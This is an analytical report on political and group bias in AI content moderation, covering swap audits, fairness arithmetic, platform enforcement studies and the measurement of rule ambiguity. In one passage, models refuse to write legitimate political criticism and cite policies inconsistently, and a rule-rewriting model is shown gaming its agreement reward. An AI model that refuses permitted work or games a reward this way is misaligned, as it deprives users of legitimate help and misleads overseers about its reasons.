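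This is evidence of asymmetry in a working moderation system. But the filter learned its rule in training rather than from a prompt, and it is nearly four years old. OpenAI's endpoint had already changed by the time Fasching and Lelkes tested it. The result is a good reason to test whether today's moderators have the same asymmetry, but it is weak evidence that they do.

Later studies using political swaps mostly test tasks other than moderation. *Beyond Western Politics* tested association, and models overwhelmingly attached positive statements to Democrats when forced to choose. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) swapped politicians' names in otherwise identical sentences and asked models whether each sentence was positive or negative about the person named. With six languages and nearly 25 million data points, it found that every model's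 answers varied significantly with the name. Replacing real politicians with made-up ones reduced the inconsistency and slightly improved accuracy in most cases. A model that rates the same sentence as more hostile when it concerns one politician could also be more likely to label it harassment, though this would depend on the rule, and many rules allow hostility towards politicians.

*Polarization by Default* looked at who wrote a post rather than whom it targeted. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google repeatedly picked ten posts from pools of 100, for a total of 540,000 simulated selections. On Twitter/X, the author's political leaning was the clearest demographic signal in the models' picks. Choosing posts to promote differs from removing posts that break a rule, though, because a platform might reasonably want variety in a feed, while a harassment rule applies to each post on its own.

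At least one incident outside an audit also looked like a mirrored pair. The OECD's *ChatGPT Flags Republican Fundraising Links as Unsafe, Raising Bias Concerns* (2026) reports that in March 2026, ChatGPT warned users that links to WinRed, the Republican fundraising platform, might be unsafe, but did not warn them about similar links to ActBlue, the Democratic one. OpenAI blamed a technical glitch. The incident involved link warnings rather than decisions about posts, and the two sites may have differed in ways that a security filter detects.

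The filter test, the forced choices and the link warnings all came out worse for Republicans, which is some evidence of a partisan asymmetry. But the filter test used an old classifier, the forced-choice task magnifies small preferences, and the link warnings came from a single malfunction. None of the three gives a usable estimate of how large the asymmetry would be in an AI moderator working from a written rule.

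### A 2026 test that swaps protected groups

The best recent swap audit without personas covers protected groups instead of parties. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) used HateCheck, a published set of test sentences for hate-speech detectors. HateCheck contains 421 sentence templates that are identical for seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. In September 2026, the researchers ran them through four current models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash.

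All four models did well by the usual standard, with balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on hateful and on harmless texts) between 95.3% and 96.6%. But changing only the group reversed the decision on 10.5% of the hateful templates for Hy4, 6.2% for DeepSeek, 2.2% for GLM and 0.9% for MiniMax. These rates aren't comparable with the share of split pairs in a two-party test, because each template has seven versions and a single differing decision counts as a reversal.

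The reversals tended to disadvantage women. Hy4 missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about the other groups, and DeepSeek missed them 4.4 points more often. Random noise would be unlikely to produce this pattern. The reasons the models gave for their labels also differed by group. When Hy4 missed a sentence of the form "I really can't stand women like you", it tended to describe it as personal dislike of an individual. When the same sentence named another group, it referred to an attack on a protected group. Either reading is arguable, since "like you" does address a single person, but it is hard to justify using one for women and the other for trans people.

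Adding HateCheck's own definition of hate speech didn't close the gap in protection for women, even though the definition lists sex as a protected characteristic. It also made one model stop catching some hateful statements about immigrants. The definition leaves immigrants out, so that change is at least consistent with it, but failing to protect women contradicts it.

The models didn't show a similar bias in their false alarms. They flagged harmless sentences about some groups more than others, but largely because HateCheck includes reclaimed slurs for only some groups. Most of the difference disappeared when Wang and Song compared identical templates. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) reports a separate audit on reclaimed slurs.

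Hy4's treatment of immigrants is the result closest to party politics. Hy4 missed hateful statements about immigrants 2.9 points more often than the same statements about other groups, and it sometimes described hostility towards them as political commentary. A model might make a similar distinction between parties, treating "Democrats like you are vermin" as an attack on a group and the same statement about Republicans as a personal insult. Wang and Song's templates don't test for this, but they could if they included the two parties and a rule that covers political affiliation.

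### Why the audits disagree

Model choice explains part of the spread, as the range from 0.9% to 10.5% shows, but the material also matters. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B raised false alarms on 85% of harmless content and missed only 8% of harmful content. OLMo-2-7B, a model of similar size, had the opposite problem, with 10% false alarms and 54% misses. But the precision and recall that Civelli and colleagues report for Llama-3.1-8B imply a false-alarm rate of only 18–20% on their 10,000 texts. *Safety-Flag* includes harmless items designed to catch models that flag too much, and the two studies also used different prompts. Calling a model strict or lenient therefore makes little sense without specifying the material and instructions.

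AI moderators can disagree because they follow different rules, even when each works as intended. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compared three guard models. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.60, but Llama Guard's agreement was only 0.34 with MD-Judge and 0.30 with Qwen3Guard. Llama Guard's list of harms comes from Meta's usage policy and gives a lot of weight to privacy and intellectual property, so some of the apparent inconsistency comes from what each developer told its model to look for.

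Some audits have tested models under real platform rules. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gave models moderation policies of varying detail and posts from Bluesky, a social network. Detailed policies made every model flag fewer randomly chosen posts, which brought the models closer to human annotators. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) tested models with Bluesky's own definitions of rudeness, intolerance and threats. *The Gray Area* (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5 Mini, the rules of Reddit communities along with the comments to judge.

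These studies use real posts without mirrored copies, so they can't isolate the effect of political side. Adding the copies would take fairly little work, since the rules, posts and prompts already exist. The auditor would still have to choose rules that apply to both the original post and its copy. Bluesky defines intolerance as "discrimination against protected groups", which leaves it unclear whether supporters of a party count. Its definition of rudeness doesn't raise that question, so it would make a cleaner test.

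Outsiders can test a model with a platform's rules, but the platform's working system may add further training, hidden instructions and its own thresholds. Only the platform, or someone it gives access to, can audit the whole system.

### Refusing to write political criticism

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026) tested whether language models would write political criticism and did not audit AI moderators. In March 2026 the Board asked ten models from six companies for protest flyers and limericks criticising leaders and governments. The models refused 14% of these requests when the target was in a country or territory where the law tolerates such criticism, such as Chile or Japan, and 34% when it was in one where the law punishes it, such as Thailand or Saudi Arabia.

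That result is worrying for people who use chatbots to write about politics, but the models were declining requests, not judging users' posts against a platform's rules. The comparison was also between countries rather than parties.

One finding relevant to moderation is that some models cited a general policy against criticising named leaders when asked to write the flyer about Xi Jinping or Mohammed bin Salman, but wrote it about Donald Trump or King Charles without mentioning any such policy. The Board warns that a model's stated reasons are not a reliable account of why it acted. The same caution applies to the reasons Wang and Song collected. They show that a model's stated standard changed with the group, but they can't prove what caused the decision.

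## Does unequal enforcement show a biased moderator?

If a moderator removes more posts or accounts from one political side than the other, the gap alone doesn't show whether the moderator is biased or fair, because it may come from what each side posts. Most accusations of political bias start from such a gap, when the side that loses more concludes that the moderator is against it. Most of the evidence from real platforms concerns human moderators, older software or crowds of users, so it provides background on AI moderators but doesn't measure them.

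### Equal error rates, unequal results

Suppose two sides each post 10,000 times, and 10% of side A's posts and 4% of side B's break a rule. On both sides, the moderator catches 80% of the violations and wrongly flags 2% of the innocent posts. (All these numbers are invented.)

| | Side A | Side B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that break the rule | 1,000 | 400 |
| Violations flagged | 800 | 320 |
| Innocent posts flagged | 180 | 192 |
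| Flag rate | 9.8% | 5.1% |
| Share of flags that are mistaken | 18% | 38% |

Each side can make an accurate complaint even though the moderator has the same error rates on both. The moderator flags side A's posts almost twice as often as side B's, while more than a third of the flags on side B's posts are mistakes, double the share for side A. The number of false alarms is about the same on each side, but side B has fewer real violations, so false alarms make up more of its flags.

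The platform can't fix this by adjusting the moderator without creating a new inequality. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), a paper about software that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend, gives the relation between the quantities:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of posts that break the rule, PPV is the share of flags that are correct, FPR is the share of innocent posts that the moderator flags, and FNR is the share of violations that it misses. If the moderator still catches 80% of side B's violations, it must flag only 0.75% of B's innocent posts to bring B's share of mistaken flags down to A's 18%. It would still flag 2% of A's innocent posts, so an innocent post from side A would be more than two and a half times as likely to be flagged as one from side B.

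Equalising the flag rates would be worse. To flag 980 of side B's posts, the moderator would have to include at least 580 that broke no rules. To flag only 512 of side A's, it would have to leave up at least 488 violations. Better accuracy helps with side B's complaint but not side A's, since a moderator that made no mistakes would still flag 10% of side A's posts and 4% of side B's.

Unequal error rates aren't proof of bias either. Suppose the moderator wrongly flags 11% of innocent posts that come close to breaking the rule and 1% of other innocent posts, from either side. If 20% of side A's innocent posts come close and 10% of side B's do, the moderator will wrongly flag 3% of A's innocent posts and 2% of B's. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) makes this point about risk scores in general: a group's false positive rate depends on how risk is distributed within the group,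 so it can mislead as a measure of fairness. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) also argues against using equal false positive rates as the standard.

A mirrored-pair audit fixes what each side posts, but researchers who study live platforms have to estimate it.

### How much of the gap comes from users' behaviour?

Jiang, Robertson and Wilson (2020), in *Reasoning about Political Bias in Content Moderation*, distinguish two standards that people often confuse. Independence requires a moderator to remove the same share of posts from each side. Separation requires equal removal rates only among posts that are alike in whatever could justify removal, such as whether they contain hate speech. The moderator in the example above fails independence but meets separation.

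The researchers applied both standards to 84,068 comments on 258 political YouTube videos. They compared a snapshot from January 2018 with one from June and treated any comment missing from the second as moderated. Comments under right-leaning videos disappeared more often. They also contained more swear words, and the videos had more dislikes. When the researchers matched comments on their language and on the video's views, likes, dislikes, political extremeness and whether it contained misinformation, they found no significant difference in moderation between left and right.

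This is decent evidence that much of the raw gap had another explanation, though the matching may have removed too much of the gap. If opponents of right-leaning videos disliked them and reported the comments below them in large numbers, those comments would have received unequal scrutiny, and matching on dislikes would partly hide it. The study also assigned a political side to the video rather than to the commenter, so a liberal's angry comment under a conservative video counted as right-leaning.

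In the best-known study of the question, published in Nature, Mosleh and four colleagues examined account suspensions. Mosleh (2024) summarises the research in *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences*. The researchers sampled 9,000 Twitter users who had posted about the US election in October 2020. Half had used the hashtag #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

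The researchers then examined the news links these users shared in the month before the election. Eight professional fact-checkers rated the trustworthiness of 60 news sites. Since many conservatives think fact-checkers lean left, the researchers also collected ratings from 970 laypeople, balanced between Republicans and Democrats. According to Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?*, the median Trump-hashtag user shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites as the median Biden-hashtag user, by the laypeople's ratings. The Trump group also shared more low-quality links by the Republicans' ratings alone. Seven other datasets, covering 2016 to 2023 and 16 countries, showed similar associations between conservatism and low-quality news.

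This is a strong answer to anyone who treats the suspension gap as proof of bias, but it is weaker as an explanation of the gap because the researchers didn't know why Twitter suspended each account. Linking to a poor news site doesn't necessarily break a rule, and the nine months included the attack on the US Capitol, so many suspensions may have had other causes. The similar size of the two ratios, roughly four for low-quality links and 4.4 for suspensions, is weak evidence that one explains the other. If Twitter suspended people only after repeated violations, a fourfold difference in violations could produce a much larger difference in suspensions. Mosleh accepts that the analysis doesn't rule out bias. Tech Policy Press' *Scientists respond to FTC inquiry into tech censorship* includes the stronger claim that conservatives face more moderation "largely because they behave differently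 online", which is plausible but can't be established from the suspension data.

A later study, *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025), avoids two of these weaknesses, the reliance on whole news sites and the restriction to posts with links. It uses Community Notes, the system through which users of X attach corrections to posts. X shows a note only if users who normally disagree rate it helpful. Of the 218,382 notes proposed between January 2023 and June 2024, 60% were on posts by Republicans. Among the 19,569 notes that X's algorithm rated helpful, the share was 70%. Republicans didn't outnumber Democrats in a random sample of posts.

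If partisan Democrats had produced the gap by writing bad notes about Republicans, the requirement for agreement should have shrunk it, but it grew. But the requirement can't make up for notes that nobody wrote. If contributors examined Republicans' posts more closely, they would find more genuine errors there and miss more in Democrats' posts. The gap probably reflects a real difference in behaviour, but 2.3 may not be the true size of that difference.

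Conservatives may break some rules more often, and liberals others. Chang, Druckman and colleagues (2025), in *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media*, analysed how more than 13 million Twitter users shared messages by members of Congress from 2009 to 2019. A standard classifier rated the messages liberals shared as more toxic than those conservatives shared. Sharing a politician's message differs from writing an abusive post, and the classifier may be politically biased. Still, a platform could easily find that its misinformation rule affects one side more and its civility rule the other. A single total for each side, combining enforcement of both rules, would hide that difference.

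### When moderators did treat the sides differently

User behaviour doesn't explain everything. In *Perceptions of Censorship and Moderation Bias in Political Debate Forums*, Shen, Yoder and colleagues studied a debate group on Ravelry, a social network for knitters. Liberals were the majority there, and conservatives complained that the volunteer moderators were biased. Most moderated users accepted that they had broken a rule but objected that similar posts by others had not been moderated.

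The researchers collected 350,376 posts by 3,320 users from 2007 to 2017. They classed users as holding minority views if other members disagreed with them in most of the threads they joined. In a check of 40 posts, disagreement closely tracked conservative opinions. To control for behaviour, the researchers used an older kind of language model to sort sentences into ten types, and treated the three types most associated with moderation as risky: personal opinions, emotional outbursts and challenges to other people's views.

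After these controls, the odds that moderators would act on a post were 5.7 times as high for a minority-view user as for a majority-view one. The researchers call the effect small, citing a Cohen's d (a standardised measure of the difference between two groups) of 0.13, but the usual conversion turns an odds ratio of 5.7 into a d of about 0.96. A likely reason for the mismatch is that moderation was rare. If moderators acted on 0.5% of majority-view posts, odds 5.7 times as high would mean they acted on about 2.8% of minority-view posts. The difference would be only 2.3 percentage points, but it is a large inequality in how often each group faces moderation, so the researchers seem too generous to the moderators in calling its impact "negligible".

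It is less clear whether the moderators caused the inequality. They judged posts that users had reported, and conservatives were heavily outnumbered. If users reported 40% of the violations by conservatives and 8% of those by liberals, moderators who decided every report correctly would still act on five times as large a share of the conservatives' violations. An AI moderator that reviews only reported posts would have the same problem, while one that reviews every post would not.

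The controls for behaviour were also crude and could have made the estimated effect too large or too small. They could have missed rudeness that was more common on one side. The researchers also picked the risky sentence types by looking at what moderators had acted on, so any bias against conservatives' style of arguing could have entered the control and made the remaining effect look smaller.

Evidence from Reddit is harder to explain by how users behave. Godfrey (2024), in *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media*, interviews Justin Huang, who studied more than a hundred Reddit communities with two colleagues. Volunteer moderators were more likely to remove comments whose politics opposed their own, and Huang says the bias isn't limited to one side. The disadvantaged side depended on who was moderating, whereas if one side were simply ruder, moderators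 of every persuasion should remove more of its comments. People may still behave worse in communities where they feel unwelcome, which could account for part of the pattern. Opposing biases can partly offset each other across many communities, but a single AI moderator would apply the same bias across a whole platform.

### What goes missing with the toxic posts

Even an accurate moderator changes the conversation if people discuss some subjects more angrily than others. In *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2026) tried to measure this change by simulating stricter moderation on five million American political tweets. They scored each tweet with Google's Perspective API and removed those above a toxicity threshold.

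A language model converted each tweet into a list of 768 numbers, with similar numbers for tweets with similar meanings. The researchers then calculated how much removing tweets shifted the collection's average and spread. Removing tweets at random had almost no effect. Removing the 3% with toxicity scores above 0.8 changed the collection about as much as deleting four of its 67 topics at random, which took out 6% of the tweets. Nearly all the change came from a narrower spread, so the remaining tweets were more alike. Apart from plain insults, the topics that lost the largest shares of their tweets included racism, Trump and Black Lives Matter.

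The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the toxic tweets politely. This cut their average toxicity from 0.71 to 0.26 and distorted the collection less than removal did, which suggests that removal had discarded more than swearing. But some of the rewrites are not very faithful. One tweet called Muhammad a paedophile, rapist and murderer, and the rewrite says only that people have described him in various ways, "including controversial ones". A platform that published this under the user's name would be attributing to them a statement they didn't make.

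Calling the change a distortion also assumes that the original mix has some value. The measure counts the loss of an original argument the same as the loss of an unusual slur, which the researchers partly acknowledge by calling it agnostic about content. It also doesn't compare left with right. A rule could remove many posts about racism while treating both parties' supporters identically, or remove very few posts overall but take nearly all of them from one side. The simulation also leaves out changes in behaviour, such as people learning to make the same point without the insult.

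### What would neutral enforcement require?

People who agree on all these numbers can still disagree about whether enforcement is neutral.

One position is that treating like posts alike is enough. Users control what they write but not how often others on their side break the rules, so the fair test is whether the same post from the other side would have received the same decision. Equal totals would require the platform to punish innocent people on one side or excuse violations on the other (580 innocent posts or 488 violations in the example). The usual worry among economists and psychologists about hidden causes matters little here, because the rule itself predicts the gap. David Rand, one of Mosleh's co-authors, told MIT Sloan that even a "completely politically neutral policy" against low-quality information would sanction conservatives more.

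Someone who holds this position should accept as evidence a mirrored-pair audit of the live system that also covers how the system selects posts for review. If the audit found a consistent asymmetry, that would show bias even if the two sides' totals were equal. The position is hard to apply to posts that have no natural mirror, and to the Ravelry problem, in which every decision might be correct but one side's violations rarely reach a moderator.

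Others argue that a large gap in outcomes needs justification even when similar posts are treated alike. This view doesn't require equal totals. An audit covers only the pairs of posts that someone thought to write, while a gap in totals can reveal faults anywhere in the process, from user reports to appeals. It is reasonable to expect the platform to explain the gap, since it has the data to do so and its users don't. If two policies would prevent the same amount of harm, the platform should also choose the one that burdens the sides more equally.

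Neutral rules might also silence people whose posts no moderator ever touches. *Spiral of Silence* (Bao and Liu, 2025) presents a theoretical model in which readers dislike both toxic posts and posts from the other political side. If readers give politics a weight of 0.7 and toxicity a weight of 0.3, a civil post by an opponent bothers them more than a toxic one by an ally. Removing toxic posts gives the civil ones more exposure, which brings mostly approval to the larger political group but more hostility to the smaller one, and some of the smaller group's civil members stop posting. This happens only when hostility between the groups and the imbalance in their sizes are both high, and the model is not based on data. If the effect is real, removal statistics would miss it because they don't count posts that people decide not to write.

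Under this position, a platform could justify unequal enforcement with evidence that users behaved differently, provided that people from both sides had judged the violations. Mosleh's lay ratings are a good start. The platform would also have to show that it had tried to provide the same protection with less uneven enforcement. Investigating every gap on every topic could become a heavy burden, so the demand makes most sense for large and lasting gaps.

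The most radical position is that the rule itself can be partisan, in which case a moderator that follows it perfectly will consistently favour one side. A rule has to say which groups it protects (immigrants but not gun owners, for instance) and what counts as harm. In a survey of 3,057 Americans reported in *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter*, Democrats were more likely to say they would block people for false, nasty or hateful content, and Republicans were more likely to say so for content that was "woke". A policy that banned only false, nasty or hateful content would therefore match Democrats' priorities better, although the survey doesn't show that Republicans want hate speech left up.

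Meta's moderation during the May 2021 violence in Israel and Palestine shows why it matters to separate a rule from its application. According to Meta's *Israel Palestine HRDD Implementation update 2025* (2025), the Oversight Board asked for an independent examination of whether Meta moderated Arabic and Hebrew content without bias. Meta commissioned a review from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility. Access Now, a digital rights group, says the review found "unintentional bias" and matched civil society reports that Meta over-enforced its rules on Arabic content compared with Hebrew. According to Lawfare, the review traced harm to Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users both to errors and to Meta's interpretation of its legal obligations. A more accurate moderator could fix the errors, but it would apply the legal interpretation more thoroughly.

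Every rule burdens somebody. A ban on death threats would fall mostly on one side if that side made most of the threats, and few people would call it partisan for that reason. Calling a rule partisan requires evidence about its purpose and its alternatives, such as whether the groups it leaves out face comparable abuse, or whether people from both sides would accept its definition of harm before learning whom it affects. Disagreement with a platform's removals isn't enough to show bias. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025) studied Arabic posts that Facebook had removed, and acknowledges that it couldn't determine whether the disagreement it found came from cultural differences or from a wider gap between Facebook and its users.

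Policy-as-prompt makes it easy to test how a change to a rule affects each political side. A platform can run the same posts through the same model under two versions of the rule, for instance with and without political affiliation on the list of protected characteristics, and compare how many posts the model removes from each side.

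## How much does the wording of a rule leave open?

Even a rule that both political sides accept will not settle every post. The best-known explanation comes from the legal philosopher Hart (1958), who imagined in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it's much less clear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart concluded that general words have a core of settled meaning, surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases. People can deduce the answer from the rule in core cases, but in the penumbra, whoever applies the rule "must make a decision which is not dictated to him". That decision can still be reasonable, but the reasons must come from outside the text, such as from a view of what the rule ought to achieve.

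Rule 4.2, which bans comparing people to animals because of their political affiliation, also has a core and a penumbra. It clearly prohibits "Democrats are cockroaches" and clearly allows "the Republican budget is a disgrace." The post about the Republicans on the school board is in the penumbra, because the rule gives no test for whether its comparison is "because of" the party or the budget. Two careful moderators could disagree about the post without either misreading the post or the rule. This is policy ambiguity, where a rule's text reasonably supports both removing a post and leaving it up.

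The core may be less secure than Hart thought. His critic Lon Fuller asked about patriots who want to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. A truck is a vehicle in ordinary language, but hardly anyone would think the rule was meant to keep out a memorial. According to Schauer's *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2008), Fuller used the example to insist that a rule's language could never determine an outcome by itself. A moderator would face the same problem if a Democrat wrote, "We Democrats are cockroaches, you'll never get rid of us." The post fits the wording of rule 4.2 but has nothing to do with its purpose.

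The software developer David Turner made Hart's example into an online game, *No Vehicles in the Park*, in which players judge whether various things break the rule. Luu, in *Why it's impossible to agree on what's allowed*, uses the game to argue that large platforms can't have moderation policies that people agree on, since players disagree even about a park. But the game is built around puzzling cases, so it can't show how often such cases come up. Finding that out requires measuring policy ambiguity, which researchers have tried to do in two quite different ways.

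### Measuring disagreement among interpreters

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, start from a panel of reasonable interpreters. Each one decides whether some conduct complies with a rule, and the researchers compute the Shannon entropy of the verdicts, a standard measure of how spread out a set of answers is:

D = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

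Here P(y) is the share of the panel that reached verdict y, and the sum runs over the possible verdicts. With two possible verdicts, D ranges from 0 bits, when all members agree, to 1 bit, when the panel splits evenly.

Suppose 12 interpreters judge the school board post, and 9 would remove it while 3 would leave it up. The entropy is −(0.75 × log₂ 0.75 + 0.25 × log₂ 0.25), or about 0.81 bits. If 11 would remove it and 1 would leave it up, the entropy is about 0.41 bits. One dissenter out of 12 therefore produces about two-fifths of the 1-bit maximum, so a fairly high figure doesn't necessarily mean the panel is deeply divided.

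He and colleagues used language models as the interpreters. Their first panel had five openly available models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The rules were 56 principles adapted from the constitution that Anthropic published in 2023 to guide Claude's training. The models read real conversations between people and chatbots and judged whether the chatbot's reply followed each rule. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations.

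These rules governed a chatbot's answers, not users' posts, and many are vaguer than a typical moderation rule. One requires a response to "demonstrate caution and conservative judgment". The figure of 20 out of 56 therefore can't be used to estimate how much of a platform's policy is ambiguous.

A panel of five also produces a dissenter fairly easily. If each model independently departed from an otherwise shared reading 13% of the time, at least one would dissent in about half of the conversations. Some rules led to much more disagreement. The five models failed to agree in 94% of conversations on whether a reply met the requirement that it "must clearly recognize a right to universal equality", probably because most conversations have nothing to do with equality. If a chatbot helps someone fix a spreadsheet, one model may decide that the reply fails to recognise the right, and another that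 the rule doesn't apply. Moderation rules cause less of this disagreement because they mostly prohibit things, and a post about spreadsheets plainly doesn't break a rule against comparing people to animals.

The second panel was a single model, Qwen2.5-32B, which judged each reply under 12 interpretive strategies adapted from principles that American judges use to read statutes. The "narrow" strategy is to go by the ordinary meaning of the words without guessing at their purpose. The "broad" strategy is to consider what the rule's designer wanted to achieve, and the "omitted case" strategy is to avoid stretching a rule to situations that the text doesn't address. Under rule 4.2, a narrow reader might leave the school board post up because its stated grievance is the budget, while a broad reader might remove it because the rule exists to stop people from dehumanising their opponents.

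The same rule can produce very different results on the two panels. The equality rule divided the five models more than any other rule, but it was the most stable of the 56 when one model applied 12 different strategies. In about three-quarters of conversations, the five models agreed unanimously on a rule requiring responses to oppose torture and slavery, but that rule was among the three that divided the strategies most. Entropy depends on the panel as well as the rule, so a platform that tested its policy on only one kind of panel could easily rewrite the wrong rules.

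### Naming a strategy, or rewriting the rule

He and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, they left the rules unchanged and told all five models to use the same interpretive strategy. They tested this on the five rules the models had disagreed on most, with 5,000 conversations.

Disagreement usually fell, but the size of the drop depended on the combination of rule and strategy, and no strategy worked best for every rule. For a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, average entropy fell from 0.59 to 0.40 under the broad strategy. For the equality rule, it fell from 0.81 to 0.55 under a strategy that treats any list in a rule as complete, but only to 0.79 under the narrow strategy. For a rule about preferring human control, it fell from 0.64 to 0.43 under the best strategy but rose slightly to 0.67 under the "omitted case" strategy.

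Some of the improvement may have come from a warning in the prompts that named a strategy, which said that rules often contain ambiguities a judge must resolve. The baseline prompt lacked this warning. The effect is still useful, because a platform that writes its policy into a prompt can easily add a sentence on how to read it. When the prompt named no strategy, all five models tended towards broad readings on average, with exceptions for particular rules. A platform that gives no instructions on interpretation is therefore accepting its model's default reading.

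The other remedy was to rewrite the rule. A smaller Qwen model proposed new wordings, and Qwen2.5-32B used all 12 strategies to judge conversations under each wording. In one version, the smaller model produced ten candidates per round and the researchers kept the one with the lowest entropy. In the other, they trained the smaller model with a reward for agreement among the strategies and a penalty for departing from the original text.

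On conversations that the researchers had not used for the rewriting, average entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027 for the rule on torture and from 0.337 to 0.016 for one on long-term risks to humanity. But an average can hide a small group of hard cases. An average of 0.027 could mean that the strategies agreed completely on 97.3% of replies and split evenly on the other 2.7%. On a platform, that 2.7% might include most of the political posts that people fight about. The same model also judged the drafts and the final wordings, so a different model might find the new text less clear.

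More worryingly, a rewrite can reduce disagreement by replacing the rule with an easier one. The torture rule originally required a response to "discourage and oppose" torture, but the new version only says that it must not "promote or condone" it. A soup recipe satisfies the new rule but arguably breaks the old one, because it does nothing to discourage torture. Seven human reviewers checked the rewrites, and most thought this one broadly kept the original meaning. They were much harsher on some of the versions produced without the penalty for straying from the original. One of those turned the rule on long-term risks into a requirement to include a "safety-promoting song or rhyme". That wording presumably scored well because it is easy to agree on whether a text contains a song.

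### Could the decision be derived from the rules?

In *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, O'Herlihy and Català (2026) measure ambiguity in moderation. Both work at Reddit, where volunteers moderate thousands of communities under the platform's rules and each community's own. AI moderators are usually evaluated by how often they match human decisions. O'Herlihy and Català object that when the rules allow two answers, this method marks one as an error only because a human chose the other.

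They ask instead whether a decision is defensible, meaning that someone could derive it from the written rules, whether or not a human moderator made the same one. A second language model, the auditor, receives the post, the rules, the community's past decisions and the decision under review. It has to cite a rule before it gives a verdict. It also has to say whether the rules would have supported the opposite decision. It then places the decision in one of three categories: robustly defensible, if a rule directly and unambiguously authorises it; plausibly defensible, if the rules are ambiguous but could reasonably support it; or indefensible. Two measures follow:

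- Defensibility index = robustly and plausibly defensible decisions / all decisions
- Ambiguity index = decisions for which the rules would also have supported the opposite decision / all decisions

O'Herlihy and Català applied this to a model's decisions on past Reddit content. Reddit did not enforce any of these decisions. In a random sample of 26,902 decisions from 398 communities, the defensibility index was 92.3% and the ambiguity index was 18.3%. The model's agreement with human labels was only 45.7% by F1, a score that combines the share of the model's removals that humans also made with the share of human removals that the model also made.

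The 46.6-point gap, the paper's main result, exaggerates the difference. F1 ignores posts that both the model and the humans left up, which are the great majority on most platforms, while the defensibility index counts every innocent post left up as a success. If humans and a model each remove 92 of 1,000 posts, and only 42 of those posts are the same, F1 is 45.7%, even though they made the same decision on 900 posts.

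A second sample of 19,899 decisions, which deliberately overrepresented contested cases, allows a fairer comparison. The model and the humans disagreed on 6,760 of these decisions, so they agreed on 66%, while the defensibility index was 87.3%. The gap is therefore about 21 points, rather than the 33 that the paper reports using F1.

The auditor found that the model's decision was defensible in 80.6% of the 6,760 disagreements. O'Herlihy and Català give two explanations: either the rules allowed both decisions, or the human had applied an unwritten norm that the model had no information about. A community may have good reasons for a norm it never wrote down, so nearly everyone there can still think a defensible decision is wrong. The auditor also found that in about 6% of decisions, the model and the human agreed on a decision that the rules didn't support.

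Neither index measures quality on its own. If 92% of posts plainly break no rule, a moderator that never removes anything will have a defensibility index of at least 92%.

The name "ambiguity index" is also slightly misleading, because a decision that is simply wrong usually counts towards the index, since the rules support the opposite decision. In reruns of the random sample, the index was about 22%, and roughly 7 of those points came from decisions the auditor called indefensible. Those cases are evidence of a bad decision or a bad audit, not of an unclear rule.

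### The same decisions under three versions of the rules

The best evidence that wording matters comes from r/AskReddit, a very large community where people post questions for others to answer. Its moderators have refined their rules for more than a decade and publish them at three levels of detail. O'Herlihy and Català had the auditor review the same 37,286 decisions three times, changing only the version of the rules it received.

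| Version of the rules | Defensibility index | Ambiguity index | Indefensible decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headings only | 97.4% | 18.2% | 962 |
| Headings with short descriptions and examples | 98.0% | 8.8% | 757 |
| Full text with exceptions and worked examples | 98.1% | 7.4% | 722 |

With the full text, the auditor found about 4,000 fewer decisions that could have gone either way. The share of indefensible decisions fell by less than one point, so it can't explain much of this change. The vague headings had seldom made a decision indefensible, but they had often allowed the alternative too. Most of the improvement came from the short descriptions, and the long list of exceptions added only 1.4 points.

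The effect was concentrated in removals, where the ambiguity index fell from 32.0% with headings only to 10.2% with either of the fuller versions. The auditor can justify leaving a post up just by finding no violation, but it needs a rule that authorises a removal. A heading such as "No questions seeking professional advice" may not make clear whether a question about a sore knee counts.

In this well-controlled experiment, fuller rules made an auditor more certain about decisions that a moderator had already made. A moderator given the fuller rules seems likely to decide more consistently, but the experiment didn't test this. AskReddit may also be a favourable case, since its moderators had years to add descriptions wherever disputes kept arising. A platform that simply made its policy longer might gain much less.

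### Can a model judge whether a rule is ambiguous?

One objection to both indices is that they depend on the judgments of a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. If the auditor interprets rules the way the moderating model does, it will tend to approve that model's decisions, and the defensibility index will partly measure how similar the two models are. This concern applies to at least one of the paper's analyses, in which the same Gemini model was both moderator and auditor.

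O'Herlihy and Català offer four replies, which vary a lot in strength. The first is that the auditor found most of the moderator's disagreements with humans defensible, which they say an auditor that merely agrees with itself would not do. This seems backwards, because an auditor biased towards the moderator would find those disagreements defensible. Another is that decisions the auditor calls ambiguous also get less stable scores when it reviews them repeatedly. But the same model produces both the labels and the scores, so one misreading could affect both.

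The AskReddit experiment shows more convincingly that the auditor responds to the text of the rules. An auditor that ignored the rules and followed its own preferences should have given similar answers under all three versions, but this auditor's answers differed. It could still respond to the text in a biased way.

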